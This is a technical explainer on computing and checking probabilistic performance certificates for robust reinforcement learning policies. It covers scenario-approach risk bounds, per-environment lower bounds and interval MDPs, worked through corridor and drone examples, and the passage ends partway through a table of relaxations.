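# Certified bounds and measured performance of robust reinforcement learning policies in unseen environments

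## What does a certificate for a robust policy claim, and what can it be compared with?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action or probabilities over actions for each situation. Policies control robots, drones and video game characters, and they regularly meet conditions absent from their training, such as a stronger wind or an unfamiliar level. Researchers call a policy robust if it keeps performing well as conditions vary.

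Some researchers now issue robust policies with a certificate. A typical certificate would guarantee that the policy succeeds at least 58% of the time in at least 95% of new environments, using a method that is wrong in at most 1% of its uses. The figures measured when the policy is run in new environments usually differ from the certified ones. Whether that difference matters depends on what the certificate covers.

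### Environments and performance

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines an MDP by its states, actions, reward function, distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The performance J of a policy in one MDP is its expected score over the randomness in a run. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, J is the probability of success.

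Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate their method on a corridor that takes five steps to cross. At every step the agent slips with probability p, and a slip ends the run. The best policy is to keep walking, and it succeeds only if it survives all five steps, so

J = (1 − p)^5.

Each value of p gives a different MDP, and so a different environment. A family of MDPs that differ only in such numbers is called a parametric MDP. The corridor has one parameter. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses a drone model with 15 parameters and 4,096 states, in which drawing a new environment corresponds to flying the drone on a new day with new weather. Environments are drawn from a probability distribution called the environment distribution,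 which is usually unknown.

For the corridor, suppose that somebody does know it, and that the state of the floor fixes p for the day:

| Floor | Share of days | p | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 80% | 0.02 | 0.904 |
| wet | 17% | 0.1 | 0.590 |
| oily | 3% | 0.2 | 0.328 |

Applying the formula to the whole distribution over p gives a distribution over J with a mean of 0.833. Averaging p first would give 0.820, which is slightly wrong.

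### The form of the statement

Pick a performance level J̃ and ask how often a new environment will fall short of it. That probability is the violation risk:

r = P(J < J̃).

In the corridor, J̃ = 0.58 has a risk r of 3%, because only oily days fall short of that level. At 0.60, wet days fall short too, and r rises to 20%. At 0.32, r is zero. Raising J̃ can never reduce r under any environment distribution, so a certified level means little without its risk.

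Whoever issues a real certificate has no such table, only a sample of environments. From that sample they compute a level J̃ and a risk bound ε such that

Pr(r ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − η.

A certificate involves two nested probabilities. The inner one, r, concerns the next environment, and the outer one, the confidence 1 − η, concerns the data. If someone repeated the procedure many times with newly sampled environments, at least a fraction 1 − η of the resulting certificates would be true.

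A naive method illustrates the outer probability. Suppose a tester visits the corridor on N days, sets J̃ to the lowest J found, and claims ε = 2%. If at least one day was oily, J̃ is 0.328 and the true risk is zero. If none was, J̃ is at least 0.590, the true risk is at least 3%, and the certificate is false. The chance of missing every oily day is 0.97^20, or 54%, for N = 20 and 0.2% for N = 200, so the confidence is 46% in the first case and 99.8% in the second. This calculation uses the 3% from the table, which is unknown in practice. Several practical methods rely on the scenario approach, a theory that bounds the probability that a solution fitted to sampled cases fails on a new case.

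Statements of this form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a term from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − η and "approximately" to the remaining risk ε. Reinforcement learning theory also uses the term in another sense. In Steier's (2026) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm is PAC if, with high probability, it outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible after a given number of episodes. That ε is a shortfall in score within one MDP, whereas a certificate's ε is a share of environments. A certificate therefore doesn't show how far the policy is from optimal, and a poor policy can have a valid certificate with a low J̃.

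A further probability comes in because J itself is rarely known, even in the sampled environments. Someone who watches 1,000 crossings on one day sees a success rate, not (1 − p)^5, and has to work out a lower bound on J from it. The per-environment failure probability β is the probability that such a bound is wrong. For the drone and five other benchmarks, Schnitzer and colleagues set β to 0.0001 and η to 0.01. (Symbols vary: they write γ for β, and the 2026 corridor paper has δ for η and B for J̃.)

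Since J is an expectation, the certificate concerns the long-run success rate in a new environment, not the outcome of the next run. For example, the corridor policy fails about one crossing in ten even on a dry day. In the corridor paper, Schnitzer and colleagues justify this choice with the example of an industrial robot in a new warehouse, where an occasional slip is tolerable but persistently low throughput is not. For a one-off medical decision, they recommend certifying the outcome of a single run in a newly drawn environment. In the corridor, such a run succeeds with probability 0.833, the mean of J.

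### Three aims

Asking for good performance in all but a share ε of environments is a compromise between two more familiar requests.

The most common criterion is a high average of J over the environment distribution. Much of the work on generalisation uses it, and certificates for it exist. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the average accuracy of language models on new problems in mathematics, programming and two other fields, where each problem serves as an environment. The bounds lie within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. The usual objection is that an expected value ignores the risk that comes from not knowing the parameters, and *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) raises it for models with several possible parameter values. In the corridor, for example, a policy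 can average 0.833 and still fail two times out of three when the floor is oily.

The other extreme is the worst case over a stated set. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey models in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in an uncertainty set, and a policy is judged by what it achieves under the least favourable choice. Researchers treat that choice as the move of an opponent called nature. This objective needs no probability distribution, but the result depends heavily on the set. If p may be anything up to 0.2, the corridor's worst case is 0.328. Extending the set to 0.3 lowers it to 0.168, even if p never reaches 0.3 in practice. A carelessly chosen set can also combine adverse conditions that rarely occur together. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*,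 give the example of a wind that may push a drone into an obstacle on its left or on its right, but is unlikely to do both.

Rickard and colleagues write the intermediate aim as an optimisation problem: find the policy and the highest level J̃ for which J ≥ J̃ holds with probability at least 1 − ε over the environments. A single policy has to achieve this without being told the parameters. In the corridor the answer is 0.590 for ε = 5% and 0.328 for ε = 1%. The tolerance works as a dial. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), setting it to 0 gives the worst case and setting it to 0.5 gives the median. (The distribution in that paper expresses Bayesian uncertainty about one unknown MDP, not variation from day to day, so its percentages mean something different even though the formula looks the same.)

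The three aims can favour different policies. For example, the corridor might also have a detour with a handrail, where the slip probability is 0.04 per step whatever the floor is like. If the detour takes ten steps, its J is 0.665 every day. The direct route then does better on average, but the detour does better at ε = 5% and in the worst case. If the detour takes fifteen steps, its J is 0.542, and the direct route does better at ε = 5% too. The detour is then better only for someone who wants protection on the oily days.

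*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) takes a hybrid approach, training policies for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of J over a chosen worst fraction of environments. On the direct route, CVaR for the worst 5% of days is 0.433. The training aim does not restrict the certificate, because the corridor method takes any finished policy as given, including one designed only for average performance.

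### Three samples of environments

Issuing a certificate and then checking it requires three separately drawn sets of environments. Researchers learn the policy on the training environments, then fix it and compute J̃ and ε on the verification environments. Afterwards they measure how often the policy's performance falls below J̃ on fresh test environments, which are not used to compute the certificate. For most of their benchmarks, Schnitzer and colleagues drew 600 environments, split them equally between training and verification, simulated up to a million runs in each, and then tested on 1,000 fresh ones.

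Policies are trained and verified on separate environments because a policy's training scores may not be a fair sample of its scores in new environments. A policy trained on 300 windy days, for example, may have found a route that happens to suit those days. The verification environments had no influence on the policy, so its scores there are a fair sample.

Ordinary benchmarks need only two sets of environments, one for training and one for testing. In Procgen, a suite of games with procedurally generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and evaluate on the full distribution. Researchers often report the "generalisation gap", the average training score minus the average test score. This gap involves no certificate, and it can mislead. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that in supervised learning, a model that performs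 at chance level on both sets has a gap of zero.

Even a fresh test only estimates r. The drone policy fell below its certified level in 3 of the 1,000 test environments (0.3%), which is consistent with a true risk between about 0.06% and 0.9%, at 95% confidence. For the corridor, unusually, Schnitzer and colleagues chose the distribution of p themselves and could compute the true risk for every J̃. Their certificate, at 99% confidence from 250 sampled environments with 1,000 runs each, stays close to the true risk without understating it.

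### Two differences, and what would count as an error

The first comparison is J − J̃, true performance minus certified performance. J varies between environments, so the result depends on which J is used. For the drone, J is the lowest true value among the sampled environments, 0.7110, and the certified level is 0.7100. The average J would be unsuitable because the certificate does not bound it. In the corridor, using the average would show a difference of 0.243 even for a perfect certificate at ε = 5%.

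The second difference is ε − r, the certified risk minus the true risk, where r is estimated from the share of shortfalls in the fresh test environments. The drone's certificate bounds the risk at 2.7%, about nine times the measured 0.3%, even though its performance bound is almost exact.

Both figures are consistent with a correct certificate, because a certificate is an inequality. Its risk bound has to cover unlucky draws of the verification set as well as typical ones. Suppose J̃ is at or below the lowest true J among 300 verification environments. By symmetry, the next environment has on average at most a 1 in 301 chance (0.33%) of having a lower J than all of them, which is about the rate measured in the drone test. The gap between 0.33% and 2.7% allows for draws in which the 300 environments are unusually easy, and for errors in estimating J in each one.

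A bound is sound if it holds at least as often as its stated confidence, tight if it lies close to the true value, and vacuous if it rules nothing out, such as a risk of at most 1 or a success probability of at least 0. A vacuous bound is always sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. The two differences measure tightness. An error would be a failure of soundness, which is harder to detect.

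A single new environment in which J falls below J̃ is not evidence that the certificate is wrong, because the certificate allows this in a share ε of environments. A measured risk above ε is more serious. If the drone's true risk were exactly 2.7%, the policy would fall short in about 27 of the 1,000 test environments, and a count above about 42 would be hard to attribute to chance. The test environments must come from the same distribution as the verification set, because the certificate does not apply under distribution shift, when the distribution met in deployment differs from the sampled one. Even when the distributions match, the certificate could be one of the wrong ones that a confidence of 1 − η permits, though at η = 1% these should be rare.

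Showing that the method is unsound requires repeatedly drawing new verification sets, issuing a certificate from each, and checking whether the share of false certificates clearly exceeds η. Published checks are mostly too small for this. In their 2026 experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times for each setting, with η = 1%, and reported sound bounds throughout. But a method that failed one time in five would still pass ten repetitions about 11% of the time, so the 99% confidence is supported much more by the proof and its assumptions than by the test.

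## How is a bound for unseen environments computed from a verification set?

Calculating the naive tester's confidence required knowing the share of oily days. The scenario approach can start from the same rule, setting J̃ to the lowest J found, but its confidence holds for any environment distribution.

### When performance is known exactly

Suppose first that the tester learns the exact J in each of N verification environments, drawn independently from the environment distribution. For a risk bound ε, let x be the highest level whose violation risk is at most ε. A certificate is true exactly when its J̃ is at most x.

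Since J̃ is the lowest of the N scores, it lies above x only if every sampled environment scored above x. But at least a share ε of all environments score x or less, since otherwise a slightly higher level would also have a risk within ε. Each draw therefore misses this group with probability at most 1 − ε, and all N draws miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to the permitted failure probability gives

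(1 − ε)^N = η, or ε = 1 − η^(1/N).

With N = 300 and η = 0.01, ε is 0.0152. Solving for N instead gives the number of environments that a tester needs:

| Risk bound ε | N at 99% confidence | N at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 180 |
| 1% | 459 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 9,206 |

Raising the confidence takes far fewer additional environments than lowering the risk bound. Making a false certificate a hundred times rarer only doubles N, but cutting the risk bound to a tenth takes about ten times as many environments. The formula doesn't include the number of states, the length of a run or the size of the neural network.

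The formula is exact if J varies continuously and cautious if many environments share the same J. For the corridor with N = 200 and ε = 2%, it gives an upper limit of 0.98^200 = 1.8% on the probability of a false certificate. The actual probability is 0.2%, because the lowest group makes up 3% of days, so the verification set is less likely to miss it than a group that makes up 2%.

In the terms of the scenario approach, the tester maximises J̃ subject to J̃ ≤ J in every sampled environment. J̃ is the only unknown in this optimisation problem because the policy was fixed before the verification set was drawn. If the tester also adjusted the policy to these environments, there would be more unknowns and this formula would no longer apply.

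*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) had already given probabilistic guarantees for new MDPs drawn from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes performance in each sampled environment is known exactly.

### Discarding the worst environments

Taking the lowest score makes J̃ very sensitive to rare bad environments. A sample of 300 corridor days contains about nine oily ones, and one is enough to bring J̃ down to 0.328. The tester can instead ignore the k lowest scores and set J̃ to the next lowest, but this makes ε larger.

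The earlier argument needs only one change. J̃ now lies above x only if at most k of the N environments scored x or less. Each environment does so with probability at least ε, so the binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing k or fewer:

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) = η.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i environments out of N. With k = 0 the equation reduces to the previous one. For larger k a computer can find ε by bisection, that is, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the solution. For N = 300 and η = 0.01 the results are:

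| Discarded, k | Share discarded | Risk bound ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 6.6% |

In the corridor, discarding ten environments (k = 10) raises J̃ from 0.328 to 0.590 if the sample has at most ten oily days, which happens about 70% of the time. The certified upper bound on the risk is then 6.6%, while the true risk is 3%. A larger sample would bring the bound closer to the true risk. For example, discarding the same share of 3,000 environments, which is 100, gives ε = 4.2%.

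The equation is the d = 1 case of a theorem about convex optimisation problems with d unknowns. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) restates the theorem and notes that its bound is not tight once samples are discarded. In the general theorem, the sum runs up to k + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(k + d − 1, k), which equals 1 when d = 1. The paper also gives a one-dimensional example in which removing the most restrictive sample k times gives exactly the binomial sum above.

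#### Fixing k in advance

The tester may look at the scores before deciding which environments to discard. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) describes discarding after the outcomes are known, which requires a larger sample. In *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014), however, the designer fixes the number of discards in advance and may then use any rule to pick them.

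Suppose a tester with 300 environments computes the certificates for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and issues the one with the most attractive combination of J̃ and ε. Each of the six is false at most 1% of the time, but they aren't always false together, so the chance that at least one is false is about 3% if J varies continuously. The chance stays below 6% because an unusually easy sample tends to make several certificates false at once. If the tester tends to choose the false ones, the real confidence could be as low as 97% instead of the stated 99%.

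A simple fix is to compute each of the six certificates with η/6 instead of η. By the union bound, the chance that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, so all six hold together with probability at least 99%. At k = 5, this raises ε from 4.3% to 5.2%.

The data can also determine k without a correction if the tester fixes J̃ first. If a user requires J ≥ 0.58, the tester can count how many sampled environments fall short and use that count as k. The binomial equation then gives the standard upper confidence limit on the unknown proportion of environments that fall short, which is valid whatever the count. So either k or J̃ may depend on the results, but choosing both after seeing them requires a correction.

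### When some of the lower bounds may be wrong

In practice the tester has only a lower bound L on J in each sampled environment, and each bound is wrong with probability at most β. In the drone paper, Schnitzer and colleagues obtain L from an interval MDP, a model in which each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. But their theorem holds for any lower bound with a stated β.

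The obvious method is to set J̃ to the lowest L. If every L is correct, J̃ is no higher than the lowest true J, and the simple formula applies. But with N = 300 and β = 0.0001, all the bounds are correct with probability only

0.9999^300 = 0.9704.

The certificate is supposed to hold with probability 0.99, so the total chance of error can be at most 1%. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is already 3%, without counting the error from sampling only 300 environments, so no ε below 1 is valid.

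Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require only K of the N bounds to be correct. If N = 300 and K = 299, at most one bound is wrong, so at least one of the two environments with the lowest true J has a correct L. J̃ is no higher than that L, which is no higher than the true J in the same environment. J̃ therefore cannot exceed the second-lowest true J, even though nobody knows which environment that is or which bound, if any, is wrong.

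The risk at the second-lowest score is the risk with one environment discarded. In general, tolerating N − K wrong bounds raises the risk ε by as much as discarding N − K environments. J̃ stays at the lowest L, and only ε changes.

The certificate can now fail in two ways: fewer than K bounds are correct, or the sampled environments are unusually easy. The two probabilities together must not exceed η. The probability that at least K bounds are correct is

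P_K = Σ_{i=K}^{N} C(N, i) (1 − β)^i β^(N−i),

so ε has to solve

P_K − (1 − η) = Σ_{i=0}^{N−K} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

The left side is what remains of η after paying for wrong bounds. For N = 300, β = 0.0001 and η = 0.01:

| K | P_K | Left for sampling error | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.9704 | nothing | no solution |
| 299 | 0.99956 | 0.00956 | 2.21% |
| 298 | 0.999996 | 0.009996 | 2.77% |

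Lower values of K only make ε worse, because almost none of the allowance is left to recover. The drone's published risk bound of 2.7% appears to be the K = 298 figure with its last digit dropped, so the theorem would have supported a bound of about 2.2% from the same data.

Trying every K and keeping the smallest ε is valid here because the best K depends on N, β and η, which the tester knows before seeing any scores.

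Another option is to make each bound more reliable by lowering β to 0.00001. All 300 bounds are then correct with probability 0.9970, which makes K = 300 possible and reduces ε to 1.64%. The smaller β also lowers L in every environment, though usually not by much. Under Hoeffding's inequality (below), for example, the margin subtracted from the average score grows by 12%.

The tester can discard the k lowest bounds and also allow for wrong ones. If at most j bounds are wrong, J̃ is no higher than the true J ranked k + j + 1 from the bottom. The drone paper's second theorem uses this idea, with k fixed in advance. For k = 5, allowing for one wrong bound gives ε = 4.8%, compared with 4.3% when performance is known exactly.

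### Computing a lower bound from runs

The corridor paper does not use a model of the environment. Schnitzer and colleagues run the policy m times in each sampled environment and compute L directly from the scores, so the method also works for robots with continuous states. The runs within an environment must be independent, and β must be fixed before anyone looks at the results.

For runs that either succeed or fail, the lower bound L on the success probability is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If s of the m runs succeed, L is the success probability at which the chance of s or more successes is exactly β. At any lower success probability, that chance would be smaller. The calculation uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a normal approximation, so the chance that L exceeds the true success probability is at most β for any number of runs.

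If scores can take any value between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound around the average score Ĵ:

L = Ĵ − (b − a) √(ln(1/β) / 2m).

The margin depends only on the possible range, so scores that are all nearly equal get the same margin as scores scattered from a to b. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured variance V as well:

L = Ĵ − √(2V ln(2/β) / m) − 7(b − a) ln(2/β) / (3(m − 1)).

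The first margin shrinks when the scores vary little. The second depends on the range but falls much faster as m grows.

On a dry corridor day, where J = 0.904, suppose that the observed success rate happens to match it exactly. With β = 0.0001 the three methods give:

| Method | L from 1,000 runs | L from 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.839 | 0.889 |
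| Hoeffding | 0.836 | 0.883 |

Clopper–Pearson does best on success-or-failure data because it is designed for them. For scores between 0 and 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50, the choice is between Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein. After 1,000 runs, Hoeffding subtracts 68 points and empirical Bernstein subtracts 30. After 100 runs, Hoeffding subtracts 215 points and empirical Bernstein subtracts 256, because Bernstein's second margin is still large.

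Schnitzer and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two simulated walking robots. Empirical Bernstein tended to give the tightest bounds with many runs, but with few runs, a fourth method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality was often the most competitive. This inequality limits how far the observed distribution of scores can be from the true one. The method replaces a small fraction of the highest scores with the lowest possible value and takes the average. This lowers the average by less than Hoeffding does when even the best scores are well below b.

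Tasks without a time limit need one more assumption because a tester sees only the beginning of a run. The bounds remain valid if a run's score cannot fall as the run continues, for example if it records whether the run has reached the goal so far. A total of positive and negative rewards can fall, but if the rewards are discounted over time and have a known minimum, the tester can subtract the largest possible future loss from the total so far.

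### A level chosen by the user

The drone method takes whatever J̃ the data support. The corridor paper starts from a level that the user requires, such as a success probability of 0.58, and bounds the risk of falling below it. The tester fixes J̃, computes L in each environment and counts the number k of bounds below J̃. The remaining N − k environments appear to meet the requirement, and the method again needs at least K of their bounds to be correct. ε solves

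Σ_{i=K}^{N−k} C(N−k, i) (1 − β)^i β^(N−k−i) − (1 − η/(N+1)) = Σ_{i=0}^{N−K} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

Each time J̃ rises past another of the lower bounds, k increases by one and the certified risk increases. If k = N, then ε = 1 and the bound is vacuous.

The count k depends on the corridor's rollouts as well as on its floor. A wet day has J = 0.590, which meets the requirement of 0.58, but after 1,000 crossings L on a typical wet day is only about 0.53. Wet days therefore count as shortfalls along with oily days, about 60 of the 300 in total, and the risk bound is above 20% although the true risk is 3%. Getting L above 0.58 on a typical wet day takes more than 30,000 crossings. Drawing more days would not help, because the problem is that J is so close to the required level.

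The new term in the equation, η/(N+1), accounts for choosing among certificates after seeing the results. The tester has to search for the best K after the runs because it now depends on k, which is unknown until then. Choosing the number of discards afterwards creates the same problem. K can take N + 1 values, from 0 to N. If the certificate for each value is false with probability at most η/(N+1), then by the union bound all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − η, and the tester may pick any.

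This protection loosens the bound. For N = 300, β = 0.0001, η = 0.01 and k = 0, each value of K gets an allowance of only 0.000033. K = 299 is no longer possible, because the chance of two or more wrong bounds is 0.00044, which exceeds the allowance. The best choice is K = 298, which gives ε = 5.0%. Without the division by 301, the same K would give 2.77%.

The correction covers the choice of K but not the choice of the level J̃, which must be fixed in advance for the theorem to hold. A user can plot the certified risk for many levels, but if they then choose J̃ by picking the best-looking point on the curve, the theorem as stated doesn't cover the resulting certificate.

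### A shorter argument

Most wrong bounds are harmless, but both theorems treat every one as if it hid a bad environment. For example, if L is 0.91 on a dry day with J = 0.904, the bound is wrong, but the error does not affect J̃ as long as some other environment has a lower L.

Going back to the first derivation with this in mind gives a smaller ε. A share of at least ε of the environments score x or less. When the tester draws one of these, its L is correct with probability at least 1 − β, and then L is at most x too. So each draw produces an L of x or less with probability at least ε(1 − β), and the lowest L exceeds x with probability at most

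(1 − ε(1 − β))^N.

Setting this equal to η gives the ε for exactly known performance divided by 1 − β. For N = 300, β = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, ε is still 1.52%, compared with 2.21% from the best K in the drone theorem. Replacing ε with ε(1 − β) also works in the binomial equation with a fixed number of discards.

This also works for a fixed J̃. Each environment then has an L below J̃ with probability at least r(1 − β), and the tester can compute the upper confidence limit for that probability from the count k. The tester doesn't have to search for K, so η doesn't need to be divided by N + 1. With k = 0, the result is again 1.52% instead of 5.0%.

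This shorter argument also avoids a weak step in the corridor paper's proof. Schnitzer and colleagues assume that the bounds among the N − k retained environments are each wrong with probability at most β. But an environment whose true J is just below J̃ is retained only when its bound is wrong, so wrong bounds are overrepresented among the retained environments. In the example, the published formula's ε is still large enough despite this error, because it is more than three times the value the shorter argument requires.

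The shorter argument also allows a larger β. The K-of-N device needs a tiny β, and the corridor paper recommends a value around η/N. With β = 5%, about 15 of the 300 bounds would be wrong, and the drone theorem could certify no risk below 12%. Under the shorter argument, raising β to 5% increases ε only from 1.52% to 1.60% and improves L on the dry day, computed from the same 1,000 runs, from 0.865 to 0.887.

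## Why is the certified performance level lower than the true one?

The certified level J̃ is usually the lowest of the lower bounds L, so it can only be as tight as those bounds. If a tester computes L from the scores of whole runs, L understates the true performance by a margin that depends on the number of runs. The margin can be much larger with the drone paper's method, in which the tester first learns a model of each sampled environment and then computes the policy's worst performance in any model that fits the data.

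### Learning an interval MDP from counts

Take one sampled environment. The tester splits the recorded runs into single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. If the agent took a certain action in a certain state H times and arrived in a particular next state c times, the estimated probability of that transition is p̂ = c/H. The method treats the H outcomes as independent trials and puts a confidence interval around p̂. With Hoeffding's inequality the interval is

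p̂ ± √(ln(2/α) / 2H),

where α is the permitted probability that the interval misses the true value. If the agent never tried the action in that state, the interval covers practically everything from 0 to 1.

The interval MDP contains every MDP whose transition probabilities all lie in their intervals. By the union bound, the real environment is one of them with probability at least 1 − β if α = β/n, where n is the number of transitions whose probabilities the tester doesn't know. The other transitions need no interval.

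### Finding the worst model

Robust value iteration finds the worst of the infinitely many models in an interval MDP by working on one state at a time. To calculate the worst-case success probability, it gives the goal a value of 1 and a crash a value of 0, then repeatedly updates the other states from the values of their successors. Each update uses the least favourable transition probabilities that the intervals allow.

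Suppose that the policy's action in some state can lead to three successors:

| Successor | Current value | Interval | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 1 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.85 |
| detour | 0.8 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| crash | 0 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |

Nature first gives every successor its minimum, which uses up 0.90 of the probability. It puts as much of the remaining 0.10 as possible on the crash, which takes 0.04, and the other 0.06 goes to the detour. The state's new value is 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.93. The updates continue until the values stop changing, and the value of the starting state is then L. (To find a new robust policy instead of evaluating a fixed one, the same procedure also picks the best action in each state.)

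If all the intervals are correct, the set of models includes the real environment, so L, the lowest performance over the set, cannot exceed the policy's real performance. L can be too high only if some interval is wrong, which happens with probability at most β. Even then, L can still be a valid lower bound, for example if the wrong intervals are for states the policy never reaches.

### How the intervals become wide

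The drone model has 86,912 transitions. If all are unknown and β = 0.0001, α is about 0.000000001. With 10,000 observations of a transition, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.033. A tester who instead records only the success rate over 10,000 whole runs needs a one-sided margin of 0.021.

The two-sided half-width grows slowly as β is divided among more transitions, because α appears inside a logarithm. It would be 0.022 with a single unknown transition and 0.036 with ten million. A large model widens the intervals more by dividing the data among many states. A state that the drone visits in 1% of 10,000 runs has only 100 observations, and the half-width there is 0.33. Errors in rarely visited states have less effect on L, but the worst-case transition probabilities may make those visits more frequent.

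The choice of interval matters more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same half-width whatever the probability, although the observed frequency of a rare event varies much less than that of an event with probability 0.5. In the drone paper, Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which accounts for this difference. With the same α and 10,000 observations, the Wilson half-width at a frequency of 0.5 is 0.030, only slightly smaller than Hoeffding's. At a frequency of 0.02, the upper limit is 0.031 with Wilson and 0.053 with Hoeffding.

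However, the Wilson interval comes from a normal approximation that is poor this far into the tails. If a transition has a true probability of 0.001, the tester expects to see it 10 times in 10,000 trials. If it happens 30 times or more, the whole Wilson interval lies above 0.001. The chance of that is about 1 in 4 million, which is about 200 times the permitted α. The error matters only if the transition is favourable, since overestimating the probability of a rare crash only lowers L. Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid the problem.

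### Assuming the worst everywhere at once

Robust value iteration finds the worst case one state at a time, so it needs a set of models in which the transition probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. Such a set is called rectangular. Interval MDPs are rectangular by construction, but real environments often aren't, because the same wind or floor affects many transitions.

For example, suppose a drone flies through two gaps. In each gap, the wind pushes it left with probability q and right with probability 0.1 − q. The drone hits an obstacle if it is pushed left in the first gap or right in the second. From the data, the tester learns that both probabilities lie between 0.03 and 0.07. The interval MDP takes the worst value in each gap separately, so it uses 0.07 for the left push in the first gap and 0.07 for the right push in the second. This gives a survival probability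 of 0.93² = 0.865. No real wind could do this, because a wind with q = 0.07 pushes right with probability only 0.03. The lowest survival probability for any single q in the range is 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.902. Over ten such pairs of gaps, the interval MDP gives 0.234 and the worst single wind gives 0.357.

Long episodes lose performance even when the wind can only do harm in one direction. Consider the corridor on a dry day, with five steps and a slip probability of 0.02, and a second corridor with fifty steps and a slip probability of 0.002. The success probability is about 0.90 in both. Suppose that a tester has 10,000 observations of every step, that the observed frequencies happen to be exactly right, and that β = 0.0001:

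| Method | L for 5 steps | L for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP, Hoeffding | 0.796 | 0.230 |
| Interval MDP, Wilson | 0.871 | 0.750 |
| Success rate of 10,000 crossings, Clopper–Pearson | 0.893 | 0.893 |

Observing the last step 10,000 times takes about 11,000 crossings, so the interval MDP has slightly more data, yet it does worse. In the longer corridor, its worst case assumes that the slip probability is at its upper limit at all fifty steps. In reality, some of the fifty observed slip frequencies would be too high and others too low, and most of the errors would cancel. The success rate of whole crossings benefits from this cancellation, so its margin doesn't depend on the number of steps.

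### More runs and shared parameters

The simplest way to bring the certified level closer to the true one is to collect more data. Hoeffding's half-width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, H, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many observations. Schnitzer and colleagues used up to a million runs per environment in the drone paper and certified levels within about 1.1% of the true performance in the worst sampled environment on all six benchmarks. That many runs are realistic in a simulator but not with a physical drone.

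These results also relied on parameter tying. If the tester knows that two transitions have the same probability, because the same formula gives both, the tester can pool their counts. This increases H and divides β among fewer intervals. All the steps of a corridor have the same slip probability, so tying gives 50,000 observations of it in the short corridor and 500,000 in the long one. The Wilson bound rises from 0.871 to 0.891 for five steps and from 0.750 to 0.892 for fifty, almost the same as the bounds from whole crossings.

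Transitions can be tied only if their formulas are identical. If the slip probability is p on one tile and 2p on the next, their data cannot be pooled, although data from either tile would help estimate the other's slip probability. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses this information too. Its method assumes that the tester knows how every transition probability depends on a few parameters, but not the parameters' values.

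One example is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known coefficients v₁ and v₂ and unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. An interval for this probability confines (θ₁, θ₂) to a strip of the plane. The coefficients vary with position, so the strips run in different directions. The true parameters must lie where all the strips overlap, and this region can be much smaller than any one strip.

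An example with one parameter shows the gain. If θ and 1 − θ both have the interval 0.4 to 0.7, an ordinary interval MDP lets nature choose 0.7 for both in different states. But θ is at least 0.4, and 1 − θ ≥ 0.4 means that θ is at most 0.6, so both θ and 1 − θ are between 0.4 and 0.6.

With probability at least 1 − β, all the original intervals are correct, and the overlap then contains the true parameters. If there is no overlap, either an interval or one of the assumed formulas is wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues treat this as a useful test of the formulas and recommend going back to the original intervals. But those intervals already use tying, which depends on the same formulas, so separate intervals for all transitions would be a safer fallback.

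### A hierarchy of relaxations

Ideally, nature would have to pick one set of parameters from the overlap and use it throughout the environment. Finding the worst such set is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore give nature more freedom than it really has, in one of three ways. The bounds remain valid because nature can still choose the real environment.

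| Relaxation | What nature may choose | Optimisation problems to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-wise | any value for each parameter within that parameter's own range | two per parameter |
| Expression-wise | any value for each transition probability within the range it takes over the overlap | two per distinct formula |
| State-wise | a different point in the overlap for every state and action | one per state and action in every round of value iteration |

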